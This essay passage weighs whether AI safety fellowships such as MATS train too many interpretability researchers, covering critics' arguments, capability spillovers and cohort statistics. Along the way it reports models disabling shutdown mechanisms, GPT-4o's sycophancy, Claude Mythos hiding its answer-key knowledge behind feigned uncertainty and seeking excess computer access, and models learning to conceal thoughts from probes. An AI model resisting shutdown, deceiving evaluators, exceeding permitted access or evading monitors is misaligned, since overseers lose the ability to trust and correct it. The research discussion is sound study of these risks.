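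The rest of his case depends on claims about interpretability itself, which have had mixed results since 2023. He argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. This has held up in some prominent cases. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, had shown that models told to expect a shutdown would sometimes disable the shutdown mechanism. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, how a colleague at Google DeepMind investigated one such case without needing to look at the model's activations. The colleague read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which of its instructions mattered more. When he told it that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the task, the resistance disappeared.

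In a similar case in 2025, GPT-4o began to flatter users and agree with them far too much. OpenAI noticed this from the model's behavior and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) says that, as far as the public knows, interpretability played no part. The example is awkward for Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford and wants to recruit more people to it. He admits that he has no success story in safety to point to.

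Segerie's pessimism about detecting deception has held up less well. One of Nanda's favorite examples of useful interpretability is a contest in which Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most of the teams succeeded, and the winners, who had a sparse autoencoder, were much faster than the others. One contest among a handful of teams can't show how much the tool helped, but the task was close to the one Segerie had considered out of reach.

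### Hendrycks and Hiscott's record of failures

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a harsher criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They want funders and companies to put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and to plan on the assumption that it won't work. A large model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. They doubt anyone can compress the parameters into such an explanation without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

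Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent", and they cite several disappointing results. Researchers studying BERT, an early language model, found a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to other kinds when they tried different data. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task, but the components they found worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

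The record is a good reason to lower expectations, but it is mostly evidence about average value. A trainee who starts today can avoid the methods that failed. Her prospects depend on the problems that remain and how many other people are working on them, and the list covers neither.

A bigger difficulty in applying Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument to training programs is that most program statistics would count their preferred alternative, representation engineering, as interpretability. Researchers using this approach look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he has a stake in the comparison. MATS trainees do this work too. Andy Arditi, one of Nanda's trainees, led a paper that found a single direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. The criticism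 therefore applies at most to the 37% of final talks in the winter of 2023–24 that were on mechanistic interpretability. A program could take Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice without moving anyone out of interpretability.

Interpretability researchers have reached a similar but narrower conclusion. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders are useful when researchers don't know what is happening in a model and need ideas, but they work less well than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks that, on the margin, more researchers should work on problems where they can measure practical progress. If that is right, part of the oversupply was in particular kinds of interpretability work, and some trainees could have done more good by changing projects while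 keeping the same mentor.

### Interpretability in a 2026 safety assessment

Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote before Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Anthropic used several interpretability methods in that assessment, which the blog Astral Codex Ten describes. Researchers used a probe to estimate that Mythos recognized 8% to 17% of its tests as tests. When they suppressed this awareness, the model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but its tendency to deceive or seek power hardly changed.

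In another test, Mythos came across an answer key by accident. Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. According to its description, Mythos decided to give the correct answer with low confidence because too much confidence would look suspicious. Mythos then answered that way. This is much closer to catching a model in a deception than Segerie expected in 2023, although verbalizers sometimes guess and can miss kinds of misbehavior that were absent from their training.

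A third result supports Segerie's separate argument that researchers couldn't make a model safe by listing its features and looking for dangerous ones, because a feature for guns might only mean that the model can recognize a gun. Mythos sometimes tried to get more access to its computer than it was supposed to have, and a sparse autoencoder showed that features for security risks were active when it did. But when researchers blocked those features, Mythos became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognize when it should stop.

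This is enough to reject the claim that interpretability has had no practical returns, but it is much weaker evidence that the field needed more trainees. Anthropic's staff did the work on a model whose internals outsiders can't examine. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best remedy for the model's test awareness was to write less obvious tests, which is a job for people who work on evaluations rather than interpretability.

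### Nanda's advice to newcomers

Nanda told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that one should expect mechanistic interpretability, his own subject, to be "disproportionately oversubscribed", and he has little reason to exaggerate how crowded it is. He thinks many people find the puzzle of how these systems work irresistible, and that the subject has better tutorials than newer ones such as control. He worried that too few people seemed excited about making AI safe in the first place, through work such as better oversight or making models harder to manipulate.

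Nanda said that the current fraction of people trying to reverse-engineer networks completely was too high, but he did not want the field as a whole to shrink much. He had once hoped for a small chance of enormous results from it, and had come to expect a high chance of moderately important ones. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, used the heading "Why mech interp is probably too popular relative to other alignment research" in a written summary, but those are not Nanda's words.

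He advises newcomers who like several subjects about equally to choose a more neglected one. But he thinks people in AI safety often exaggerate how easily researchers can switch. He expects he would be much less effective in another field, because he finds interpretability's problems beautiful and needs the quick feedback.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much fit would have to matter. The 24th interpretability trainee adds 6 units, while an equally suitable person would add 13 in control. The trainee should stay in interpretability only if she would be less than 46% as productive in control as that person (6 divided by 13). A gap that large is believable for the best researchers but seems less likely for a typical beginner. Wiblin doubted that many people of 19 or 20 are suited to interpretability but not to control, and Nanda replied that he had only his intuition to go on.

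Nanda also distinguishes between applicants and researchers. He wants many good people to apply in every subject, including interpretability, because applicants are bad judges of where they fit. Someone who falls just short in AI control might be a solid interpretability researcher and would lose out by never applying to interpretability. The field can therefore have many applicants and still have too few researchers, if its teams and mentors can't take more people.

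He thinks better marketing is part of the remedy. In his view, most AI safety researchers are bad at making their work sound exciting, and control could appeal to the same people if its researchers presented it as a contest of wits with a scheming machine. That would change newcomers' first choices without anyone having to turn them away from interpretability.

### Amodei's case for more people

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the field to grow quickly. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that would reliably find a wide range of problems in a model, and expected researchers to achieve it within five to ten years. But he also thought AI systems as capable as a country full of geniuses might exist by 2026 or 2027, and described this as a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

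Amodei thought it was an ideal time to join interpretability because recent work on circuits had opened up many lines of research at once. If so, the value of each additional trainee might be falling much more slowly than critics assume. He especially wanted academics, independent researchers and neuroscientists to join, since much of the work needs little computing power.

The field is small compared with AI research as a whole. Nanda put it at a couple of hundred people. At that size, five to ten years of work is 1,000 to 2,000 person-years. Finishing it in two years would take 500 to 1,000 people, even if they could divide the work perfectly. Fellowships can't supply that many, since even MATS probably trains no more than about 120 a year.

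Amodei mostly compares interpretability with the rest of AI, while the critics compare it with other safety research, so their arguments conflict less than they seem to. Both sides might be pleased if a physicist left chip design to work on interpretability. They disagree about trainees who have already decided to work on safety. For those trainees, the small size of interpretability is little reason to choose it, because control and oversight are small fields too.

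The urgency can also count against interpretability. If its main benefit arrives in 2032 and dangerous systems arrive in 2028, a trainee might do more good by improving a monitor that companies can use now. Amodei would reply that the scan doesn't have to be complete, since every advance makes it easier to find problems. The Mythos assessment supports him on this, but it is less encouraging about Anthropic's goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

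Amodei's medical comparison is a good argument for a balanced mix of research. A doctor uses a scan to find a disease, prescribes a drug, and uses another scan to see whether the drug is working. The scan and the drug are each more useful when the other is available. Likewise, each additional interpretability researcher makes work on training and oversight more valuable. Amodei wants companies to keep interpretability separate from training, so that models don't learn to look safe to interpretability tools. Other researchers therefore have to develop ways to fix the problems that interpretability finds.

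Potts says that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave, while also making a serious long-term investment in interpretability. He also recommends that interpretability research expand beyond AI safety. That may be good advice for interpretability researchers, but it weakens the case for paying them with philanthropic money meant for safety.

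### Would they have worked on safety anyway?

In the example so far, the interpretability trainee would otherwise have worked on control. But she might instead have become a quantitative trader or worked on making AI more capable. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that interpretability has brought in many people who otherwise wouldn't be doing safety work, possibly including himself. Segerie accepted that it was very successful at recruiting technical people, though he thought most of them would then do better in another subject.

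If s is the share of interpretability's recruits who would otherwise have done other safety work, the average gain from attracting one more is

gain = v_I − s × v_C

where v_I is what the recruit adds in interpretability and v_C is what she would have added in control. With the earlier values of 6 and 13, attracting people to interpretability does good overall as long as fewer than 46% of them would have worked on safety anyway. If all of them would have, each recruit costs 7 units. The same subject, with the same number of people, can be a drain on AI safety or one of its best sources of talent.

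Nobody has published a survey that measures how many trainees would have entered AI safety without interpretability. The best available clue is that most MATS applicants in 2026 probably applied to streams in at least two research areas. By that stage, many people who wanted to do interpretability were willing to do something else, but they might never have got that far without it. If a student discovers AI safety through a tutorial on GPT-2 and applies to a control stream three years later, her application will make it look as if she didn't need interpretability to draw her in.

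For a fellowship with a fixed budget, a trainee's history matters less than who would otherwise have had her place. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS couldn't afford all the trainees its mentors wanted, so an extra place in interpretability usually meant one fewer in another subject, even if the trainee who got it would otherwise have left AI safety. The loss was smaller if the applicant who missed out found another way into the field.

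That winter, interpretability had more than twice as many trainees as oversight and control. Few people worked on control anywhere, and interpretability was much easier to learn without a fellowship, so MATS probably could have gained something by moving a few places from interpretability to control. It's hard to argue for moving more than a few, because control also needed mentors, and some of the interpretability trainees would have been worse at control work.

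The complaint is much weaker against free teaching materials, because a student who works through an interpretability tutorial at home doesn't take anyone's place. If she would otherwise have spent the weekend on something unrelated to AI, the field loses nothing, and she may later apply to work on AI control.

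## Whether interpretability training helps AI capabilities

Philanthropists pay for interpretability training to make AI safer, but it could also help companies build more capable AI systems. Trainees might take jobs improving those systems, or developers might use what interpretability researchers publish. Both have probably happened to some extent, but there is little evidence that either has made much difference so far. Published ideas became a stronger reason for concern in 2026, when one company used interpretability directly in model training.

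### Trainees who go into capabilities work

Training speeds up capabilities through people only if some trainees end up in capabilities work, and if the program made this more likely or made them better at it. They also have to achieve more than whoever would otherwise have had their jobs. For N trainees, the effect is roughly

extra capabilities work = N × (p₁v₁ − p₀v₀)

where p₁ is the chance that a trainee goes into capabilities work after the program, and p₀ is the chance that she would have done so without it. The v terms are what she would add in each case, beyond what the company's next choice would have added. If a program halves the chance from 10% to 5% but doubles what she adds, the two effects cancel out. If it makes her only 50% more productive, the program slightly slows capabilities work.

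MATS has data only on p₁. In its 2024 survey, one of the 72 alumni who answered (1.4%) was working on capabilities. Kidd had earlier given a figure of 3.7%. The difference may be only one person, since two out of 54 alumni is 3.7%. Kidd also mentioned an alumnus who had joined a capabilities team at a leading AI company and moved to safety projects as soon as they could.

One person is too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 72 were a random sample of alumni, the true share could plausibly be as high as 7.5%. They weren't a random sample, because 54% of alumni, or about 85 people, didn't answer, and someone who had left safety for a capabilities job might well have ignored a survey from a safety program. If a tenth of those 85 worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%, and if a quarter did, it would be 14%. If all of them did, it would be 55%. The survey alone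 can't rule that out, but it would contradict Kidd's later claim that 80% of early alumni work on AI safety.

The number p₀ is harder to find. Many trainees in the winter of 2023–24 said that without MATS they would have spent those months in technical jobs outside safety, on coursework or on independent research. Some of those jobs may have been in capabilities, so MATS could have drawn people away from that work. MATS hasn't published the number of trainees who took capabilities jobs by research topic, so it's unclear whether interpretability trainees are more or less likely than others to take them.

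Some critics expect people trained in interpretability to be more likely to move into capabilities work. One argued that interpretability is the safety subject that best prepares people for ordinary machine learning jobs, and that many young researchers choose it partly for that reason. The claim about job preparation is doubtful, because most interpretability projects involve little of the large-scale training and production software that a capabilities team works on.

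### Safety staff at companies that build frontier models

Most surveys would count an interpretability researcher at Anthropic as working on safety, but Anthropic also builds some of the world's most capable models. She could help build them by moving to another team, producing research that improves the company's products, or just making the company more attractive to other good researchers.

The same critic thought Anthropic and Google DeepMind support junior interpretability researchers partly because some will later work on capabilities. Another safety researcher was skeptical, especially about Nanda's group at MATS, which DeepMind doesn't fund directly. The critic partly conceded the point about Nanda, who seems to have unusual freedom, but still thought DeepMind would be less willing to let employees mentor if the research didn't impress machine learning engineers. Neither had figures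 on how many people change teams.

Readers disagreed in a similar way in the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). One guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to help the rest of the company with capabilities. Another thought that such teams choose their research almost independently, and that the company influences them mainly through hiring and culture. The first reader then described a milder pressure, in which people want to impress their colleagues, who are most excited by work that improves models.

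Kidd acknowledged in 2024 that well-meaning young researchers might change their values after joining AI companies, or find it hard to raise the alarm. MATS planned a workshop that summer on safety culture at these companies. A workshop may help researchers recognize the pressure, but it won't change which research their managers reward.

Safety employees at these companies are not all capabilities workers. If a researcher finds a hidden goal in a model before its release, the company may sell a better product, but it has also avoided releasing a dangerous one. The effect on capabilities depends on whether the company would otherwise have delayed the model or released it.

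### Whether to publish

A published finding speeds up capabilities only if developers learn something useful from it, use that in a system that still works at a large scale, and do so sooner than they would have otherwise. A training program shares responsibility only if it helped produce the finding.

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* concludes that interpretability had rarely improved AI capabilities by 2023. Most advances had come from broad insights and trial and error, with little detailed understanding of networks. But interpretability may have looked harmless only because it didn't work very well yet. Tools good enough to help align a model would probably also be good enough to help make it more capable.

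The essay recommends showing findings that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. It also warns that a few publications will account for most of the impact. Five harmless papers are therefore weak evidence that a sixth, much more important one will be harmless too.

It is hard to tell which paper is the sixth. One commenter considered alignment and capabilities "all one tech tree" and doubted that anyone could predict which insights would help alignment more. Lucius, one of several researchers whose opinions the essay includes, thought that aligning language models would require understanding them well enough to write one by hand roughly as good as GPT-2. Someone who could do that could probably build better models too. He suggested that researchers at least start informally promising to keep each other's findings secret.

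If he could, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would create a large interpretability community whose members shared everything with each other, published nothing, and promised not to use the results to advance capabilities. Nanda was strongly against such secrecy because he wanted a large field that included academics, some of whom would inevitably be excited about capabilities. He thought choosing what to research mattered more than choosing whether to publish, since a project that would do harm if published was probably not worth doing.

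Both sides also point out that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. One reader of the essay thought this made publishing clearly good for safety's progress relative to capabilities. In *Interpretability externalities case study*, a later discussion of the same problem, another reader drew the opposite conclusion, because the imbalance makes any general advance likely to be used for capabilities.

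A simple example shows how both could be right. Suppose there are 200 interpretability researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers, and a new paper makes its readers 1% more productive. If every interpretability researcher reads it, interpretability gains the equivalent of two researchers. If only 5% of capabilities researchers read it, capabilities gains the equivalent of ten. Interpretability has grown by 1% and capabilities by 0.05%, so safety has gained in relative terms even though most of the extra work is on capabilities. Someone who cares most about safety's share of the effort would publish the paper, but someone who cares most about how soon dangerous systems arrive might not.

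Another argument against publishing uses a thought experiment about a sealed laboratory that does only interpretability research. If the laboratory keeps its findings secret, no one else can use them to make AI safer. If it shares them with a few leading companies, those companies may use them to get more out of their models, and if it publishes them, anyone can do the same. The writer who proposed the thought experiment considered research most dangerous when it shows more clearly how a model thinks without providing a reliable way to change that thinking.

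That rule seems too strict. A probe that detects deception but can't correct it could still lead a company not to release a model. A precise way to control a model's behavior, which is safer under the rule, could be very valuable commercially. The writer also admitted that interpretability research often seemed to be ignored by developers and might be essential for checking whether people had really gained control of an AI system.

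### The rocket analogy

One critic compares interpretability with the space race, which took up 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon takes much of the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The scientists could believe they were exploring space while the government paid for military technology. Similarly, interpretability researchers might believe they are making AI safe while their employers hope to find and fix inefficiencies inside models.

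The history only partly supports this. Less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, as one commenter pointed out, and NASA adapted military rockets more often than the military adapted NASA's. Much of the spacecraft technology had little to do with missiles. The critic could still reply that NASA's budget would have been much smaller without the military rivalry.

In the strongest reply, one researcher didn't think anyone had used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened anyway. The researcher thought interpretability's quick feedback was enough to explain its popularity, without any commercial motive. When someone suggested that Chris Olah's writing had shaped many people's thinking about neural networks, much as a good linear algebra textbook might, the researcher asked for an example of interpretability work that had greatly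 changed capabilities researchers' intuitions.

Textbook-style influence is hard to measure. In the earlier discussion about publishing, two people negotiated a bet on whether any of Olah's work would be among the ten things that leading engineers most recommended reading. But even a large influence of this kind would be weak evidence for the claim about employers' motives, because a company has little reason to pay for a benefit that every competitor shares.

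The best specific example anyone offered under the rocket analogy was Hyena, an alternative to the transformer's attention mechanism. The researcher who had asked for evidence admitted they had not looked at it closely.

### From induction heads to Mamba

Hyena belongs to a line of research that drew on a discovery from interpretability, the induction head. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If "Dr Okafor" appears in a text and "Dr" appears again later, the head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers argued that heads like this account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

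Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Here uᵢ is the new input, xᵢ is the summary, yᵢ is the output, and A, B, C and D are learned parameters. Processing long texts this way takes little compute, but the model can't recover anything it left out of the summary.

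In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues investigated why state space models were worse than transformers at language. They tested small models on an induction task and on a similar task that required remembering several pairs of items. Existing designs did badly, so they built a new one, H3, to do both. They also trained larger versions, with about 125 million parameters, on ordinary web text. The last column shows perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model's next-token predictions are, so lower is better.

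| Design | Induction task | Recall task | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they took their tasks from work on the "mechanistic basis for in-context learning in Transformers", and they cite Anthropic's paper for the claim that the abilities these tasks test are important. They took the recall task itself from another source, though, and the older designs did less badly on it than on the induction task, scoring 78% and 86%. The induction task therefore probably made their weakness easier to see.

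Interpretability contributed less to the solution. H3 uses one part of the model to remember recent tokens and another to carry information across the whole text, then multiplies signals together to compare them. Fu and colleagues took the multiplication from linear attention, an existing version of attention that needs less computation. In their most impressive result, a version of H3 with two ordinary attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the transformer. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, so most of the improvement seems to have come from adding attention back.

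*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) built on H3 and described its tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% less training compute. That saving would matter if it held for the largest models. It would put a company whose computing budget quadrupled every year about two months ahead of where it would otherwise be.

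Hyena's success on small, interpretability-inspired tests may not carry over to real language modeling. *Zoology* (2023) compared 17 language models and found that the best designs of Hyena's general type were still up to 2.1 perplexity points worse than attention. Differences in how well the models recalled earlier information explained 82% of the gap. On a recall test, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a model of Hyena's type with 1.4 billion. The interpretability-inspired tests had identified a real weakness, but solving the small versions had not removed it.

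Mamba is a better candidate for a lasting advance. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) let the model's parameters depend on its input, so the input affects what the model keeps in its summary and what it discards. They say they built on intuition from two small tasks, one of them induction. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size and produced text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

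Gu and Dao would quite possibly have found the selection mechanism without induction heads. They call it "quite natural" and say that earlier researchers had tried special cases of it. Their other motivating task, in which a model has to copy some tokens and ignore the rest, adapts an older test. The main obstacle was that selection made the model slow to train, and they overcame it with an algorithm designed around the memory of graphics processors. H3 helped here too, but its help had nothing to do with interpretability. According to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), the fast software that Fu and colleagues wrote for H3 was a direct ancestor of later methods of this kind.

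The tests have outlasted some of the designs. *MDN* (2026) and *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) both use the recall test from *Zoology* to assess new designs. Even if H3 and Hyena are never used in a leading model, the research that began with them still helps people find weaknesses in transformers' competitors.

In the 2023 discussion of H3, one participant wrote that no advance attributed to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Since then, Mamba has appeared, and developers have released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention, such as AI21's Jamba. The claim is therefore out of date as a general defense of interpretability, although it is still unclear how much research on induction heads contributed to these models.

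Potts presents H3 as one of interpretability's successes. He also says careful study of transformers led to better ways of representing word order, which helped make today's very long prompts possible. That would be a much larger contribution to capabilities than H3, and the participant who was skeptical about H3 listed the same improvement among the few changes to network design that had lasted. But Potts calls this interpretability only "in a broad sense". If every careful analysis of a network counts as interpretability, the field has contributed more to capabilities, but safety training programs are responsible for a smaller share of that contribution.

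Anthropic's researchers discovered induction heads, which inspired H3, so philanthropically funded training deserves little of the credit or blame. The case is more useful as a warning about trusted reviewers. H3 appeared in the same year as the paper on induction heads, and a reviewer looking for dangers in a paper about how transformers learn from their prompts might not have thought of state space models.

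### Using a model's activations to train it

H3 used an insight from interpretability, while Goodfire, the specialist interpretability company, has used an interpretability tool directly in training. In *Features as Rewards*, published on 11 February 2026, Prasad and colleagues at the company used the tool to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up.

Researchers started with probes that estimate from a model's activations whether it believes what it is writing. They then used the probes' estimates as the reward in reinforcement learning, to train the model to correct or withdraw doubtful claims. Hallucinations fell by 58%. A common alternative is to have a second language model judge the answers, but the probes cost about a hundredth as much as using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

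If judging answers made up 10% of the cost of a training run, making it a hundred times cheaper would save only 9.9% of the total. Developers may benefit more from being able to reward qualities that were previously too expensive to check.

Fewer false statements make a model both safer and more useful, so this research is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities work. Goodfire wants to use interpretability more broadly, to control what a model learns in training. Its *Intentional design* compares training to an extremely expensive lottery ticket, because developers can't predict in detail what a model will learn. Goodfire announced the plan alongside a $150 million investment that valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

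Apart from concerns about speed, many safety researchers object to training against an interpretability tool, which they call "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and training on interpretability* describes the standard example, in which a developer penalizes signs of bad thoughts in a model's activations, and the model learns to have the same thoughts in a form the tool can't detect. The model's score improves, but the developer can no longer notice the problem.

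Goodfire reduced this risk by running the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training therefore couldn't earn a reward by changing its own activations, although it could still learn to write text that misled the probe. After training, the probe identified successful corrections about as well from the new model's activations as from the original's, so Goodfire argues that developers can keep using it as a monitor.

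This is encouraging, but it is one result about one behavior. A model with a hidden goal might try to conceal it from a probe, which a model that makes up a fact usually doesn't do. Critics also expect training to push bad behavior into parts of a model that researchers don't yet understand, where a test with a known probe could miss it.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) defends studying the method. The author doesn't know whether using it on frontier models would be good overall, but thinks it could greatly help safety and that someone has to do the research to find out. One reply distinguishes research from sales and objects to Goodfire charging frontier companies for help training models this way. It argues that interpretability tools should be kept as an independent test of whether a model is aligned, much as a teacher keeps exam questions out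 of lessons.

These positions are compatible. A researcher could train a small open model against one probe and check it with others not used in training, without helping a company do the same to its main product. The results would show how quickly the probes stop working, which safety researchers need to know whether or not they approve of the method. Goodfire's critics have a stronger point when they ask who would decide that the method was safe enough to sell.

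### Small projects and other subjects

Trainees have done this kind of research too, so training programs can't assume that only companies take this risk. The defense of using model internals mentions work by Anthropic's fellows and by FAR.AI.

Most trainee projects are still much less likely to help capabilities than research at a large company. A trainee usually studies an open model and has ten weeks to find something new. A company researcher can test an idea on a frontier model, and her colleagues can use it without waiting for a paper. Nanda thinks newcomers worry far too much about helping capabilities and "should chill out", because a first project is very unlikely to have any effect, good or bad.

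Interpretability research on small models can still help capabilities. The tests that exposed the weakness in state space models used two-layer networks and sequences of 20 or 30 tokens, so any trainee could have run them. The risk is low mainly because beginners seldom discover anything so useful. But some trainees do produce influential work, as Cunningham did with sparse autoencoders while at MATS, and a program that hopes for such work can't assume that capabilities researchers won't use it.

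*Interpretability externalities case study* suggests aiming research at questions with obvious safety uses, such as what a model values. A general theory of how networks store information is more likely to help someone design a faster network than a finding about values is. The objection is that narrow projects tend to solve problems researchers already know about, while a general theory might reveal ones they don't. A beginner with ten weeks is unlikely to produce a general theory anyway, so the narrower project seems the better choice.

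Moving trainees to other subjects wouldn't remove the risk. Evaluation researchers write tests that show developers where their models fail and give them a score to improve. One participant in the H3 discussion worried that interpretability research on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, might help someone strengthen it. Another replied that ordinary behavioral tests would probably provide the same information more easily. SPAR has offered a project to build a benchmark for this ability, so the worry applies to evaluations at least as much as to interpretability.

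Reinforcement learning probably carries more risk than either. Someone who learns to reward a language model for honest answers can use much of the same code to reward it for writing better programs, and companies need people with that skill. In 2023 the safety researcher Stephen Casper made a similar point about ideas rather than skills. He thought interpretability might not be the main concern, since reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, was already changing the world. Safety researchers were only then asking whether it had done more good than harm. He also noted that many methods for making networks easier to interpret make them perform worse.

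No published survey compares how many trainees from each subject go into capabilities work, so this ranking is a judgment about skills. The subject may also matter less than the project. A developer can use the same probe to detect when a model is making things up or to provide the reward for training its successor, and a program would count both projects as interpretability in its statistics.

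## How programs reduced interpretability's share after 2024

MATS nearly halved interpretability's share of its trainees, from 44% in the winter of 2023–24 to 23% the following winter, mainly by accepting fewer interpretability mentors. The share has not clearly fallen since, and because the program kept growing, MATS may now train more interpretability researchers a year than it did before the cut. Some of them do a different kind of research, though, because several leading interpretability mentors have stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

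### The plan for summer 2024

In May 2024, Rocket and colleagues announced that MATS would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". They thought mechanistic interpretability had been over-represented in the winter cohort, where 37% of the final talks were about it. They wanted to give more of the program to evaluations, oversight and control.

Rocket and colleagues presumably meant that MATS had more interpretability than the field needed. They can't have meant more than people wanted, because it was still the most popular subject among both applicants and prospective mentors. They didn't say what the right share would have been or how they had judged the old one to be too high. MATS already tried to avoid supporting mentors who could easily recruit through universities, and that may have counted against some interpretability researchers.

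One reader noticed that the upcoming summer cohort still had many interpretability mentors and asked whether the change had happened yet. MATS replied that it planned to devote 35% of the summer's research to interpretability, 27% to oversight and control, and 17% to evaluations. Compared with the winter, interpretability's share would fall by nine percentage points, and the share for oversight and control would rise by ten. The share for evaluations would fall by one point, although MATS had just said that evaluations would grow.

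The list of mentors suggests that MATS came close to its target for interpretability. Kidd's *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, slides for a talk in Japan, lists 39 mentors or mentoring teams for that summer. Thirteen (33%) are under interpretability, eight under evaluations, and eight under oversight and control. With groups of equal size, oversight and control would have had only 21% of the trainees, so MATS must have planned larger groups there or expected some mentors to supervise work outside their category.

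MATS probably couldn't have cut interpretability much further that summer. According to the same slides, it received 60 mentor applications and had 39 groups to fill, so it could turn down few applicants. For the next winter, it received 87 applications and accepted 38 mentors.

### Shares and headcounts

That winter's cohort, which MATS also calls Winter 2025, is the clearest case of a deliberate reduction. MATS says it "deliberately rebalanced its research portfolio" by reducing the share of interpretability and increasing the shares of evaluations and of oversight and control. The table compares this cohort with the ones before and after it.

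| Cohort | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control | Interpretability's share of these three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 44% | 18% | 17% | 56% |
| Summer 2024 (planned) | 35% | 17% | 27% | 44% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 23% | 22% | 31% | 31% |
| Early 2026 | 26% | 27% | 18% | 37% |

The last row comes from Kidd's interview with The Cognitive Revolution and is approximate. His figures add up to 102% when the subjects omitted from the table are included. Labenz had asked about mentors, but it is unclear whether Kidd was counting mentors or trainees. Interpretability's share had stopped falling in either case. If he was counting trainees, it had risen three percentage points in a year. If he was counting mentors, it had risen eight points from 18% in the winter of 2024–25.

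MATS's target for reducing interpretability's share would still have meant training slightly more people in it. In the winter of 2023–24, about 28 of the program's 63 trainees (44%) were in interpretability. The target of 35% for the following summer would have been about 31 people in a cohort of 90.

| Cohort | Trainees | Interpretability's share | Interpretability trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 44% | 28 |
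| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 35% (planned) | 31 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 23% | 18 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 23–26% (assumed) | 23–25 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 20–33% (estimated) | 24–40 |

The figure of 90 for Summer 2024 is approximate. In April 2025, MATS (2025) said its last two programs had about 80 to 90 trainees each. The second had 77, so the first was probably near the top of that range. For Summer 2025, MATS gives the total number of trainees and describes five tracks, but doesn't say how many trainees were in each. The assumed range for that cohort runs from the previous winter's share to the share Kidd gave in early 2026.

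The actual number of interpretability trainees fell by about ten in the winter of 2024–25, but it has probably recovered since. In a cohort of 120, any share above 23% means more interpretability trainees than in the winter of 2023–24, when the subject was most dominant.

The number of people MATS trains in interpretability also depends on how many cohorts it runs. The two cohorts that began in 2024 had about 59 interpretability trainees in total, if the summer cohort went as planned, and the two in 2025 had perhaps 42. In 2026, MATS moved to three fellowships a year. If these average 100 trainees each, MATS will train more than 59 people a year in interpretability as long as at least 20% of trainees work on it.

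These figures exclude people who take only Nanda's preliminary course. The course has stayed about the same size, so the cut barely changed how many people MATS introduced to interpretability.

### Mentors, places and tracks

MATS reduced interpretability's share mostly through its choice of mentors. For the winter of 2024–25, it accepted 29% of mentor applicants in interpretability and 50% of those in other subjects. MATS describes the low acceptance rate for interpretability as one of the biggest differences between the mentors who applied and those it accepted.

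The program didn't also use group sizes to lower interpretability's share. Interpretability mentors had the largest groups that winter, which undid part of the reduction. A program that wanted a lower share could have accepted the same mentors and given those in interpretability fewer places each, but this would have taken places from people its advisors had just rated highly, and some trainees would have lost the chance to work with them.

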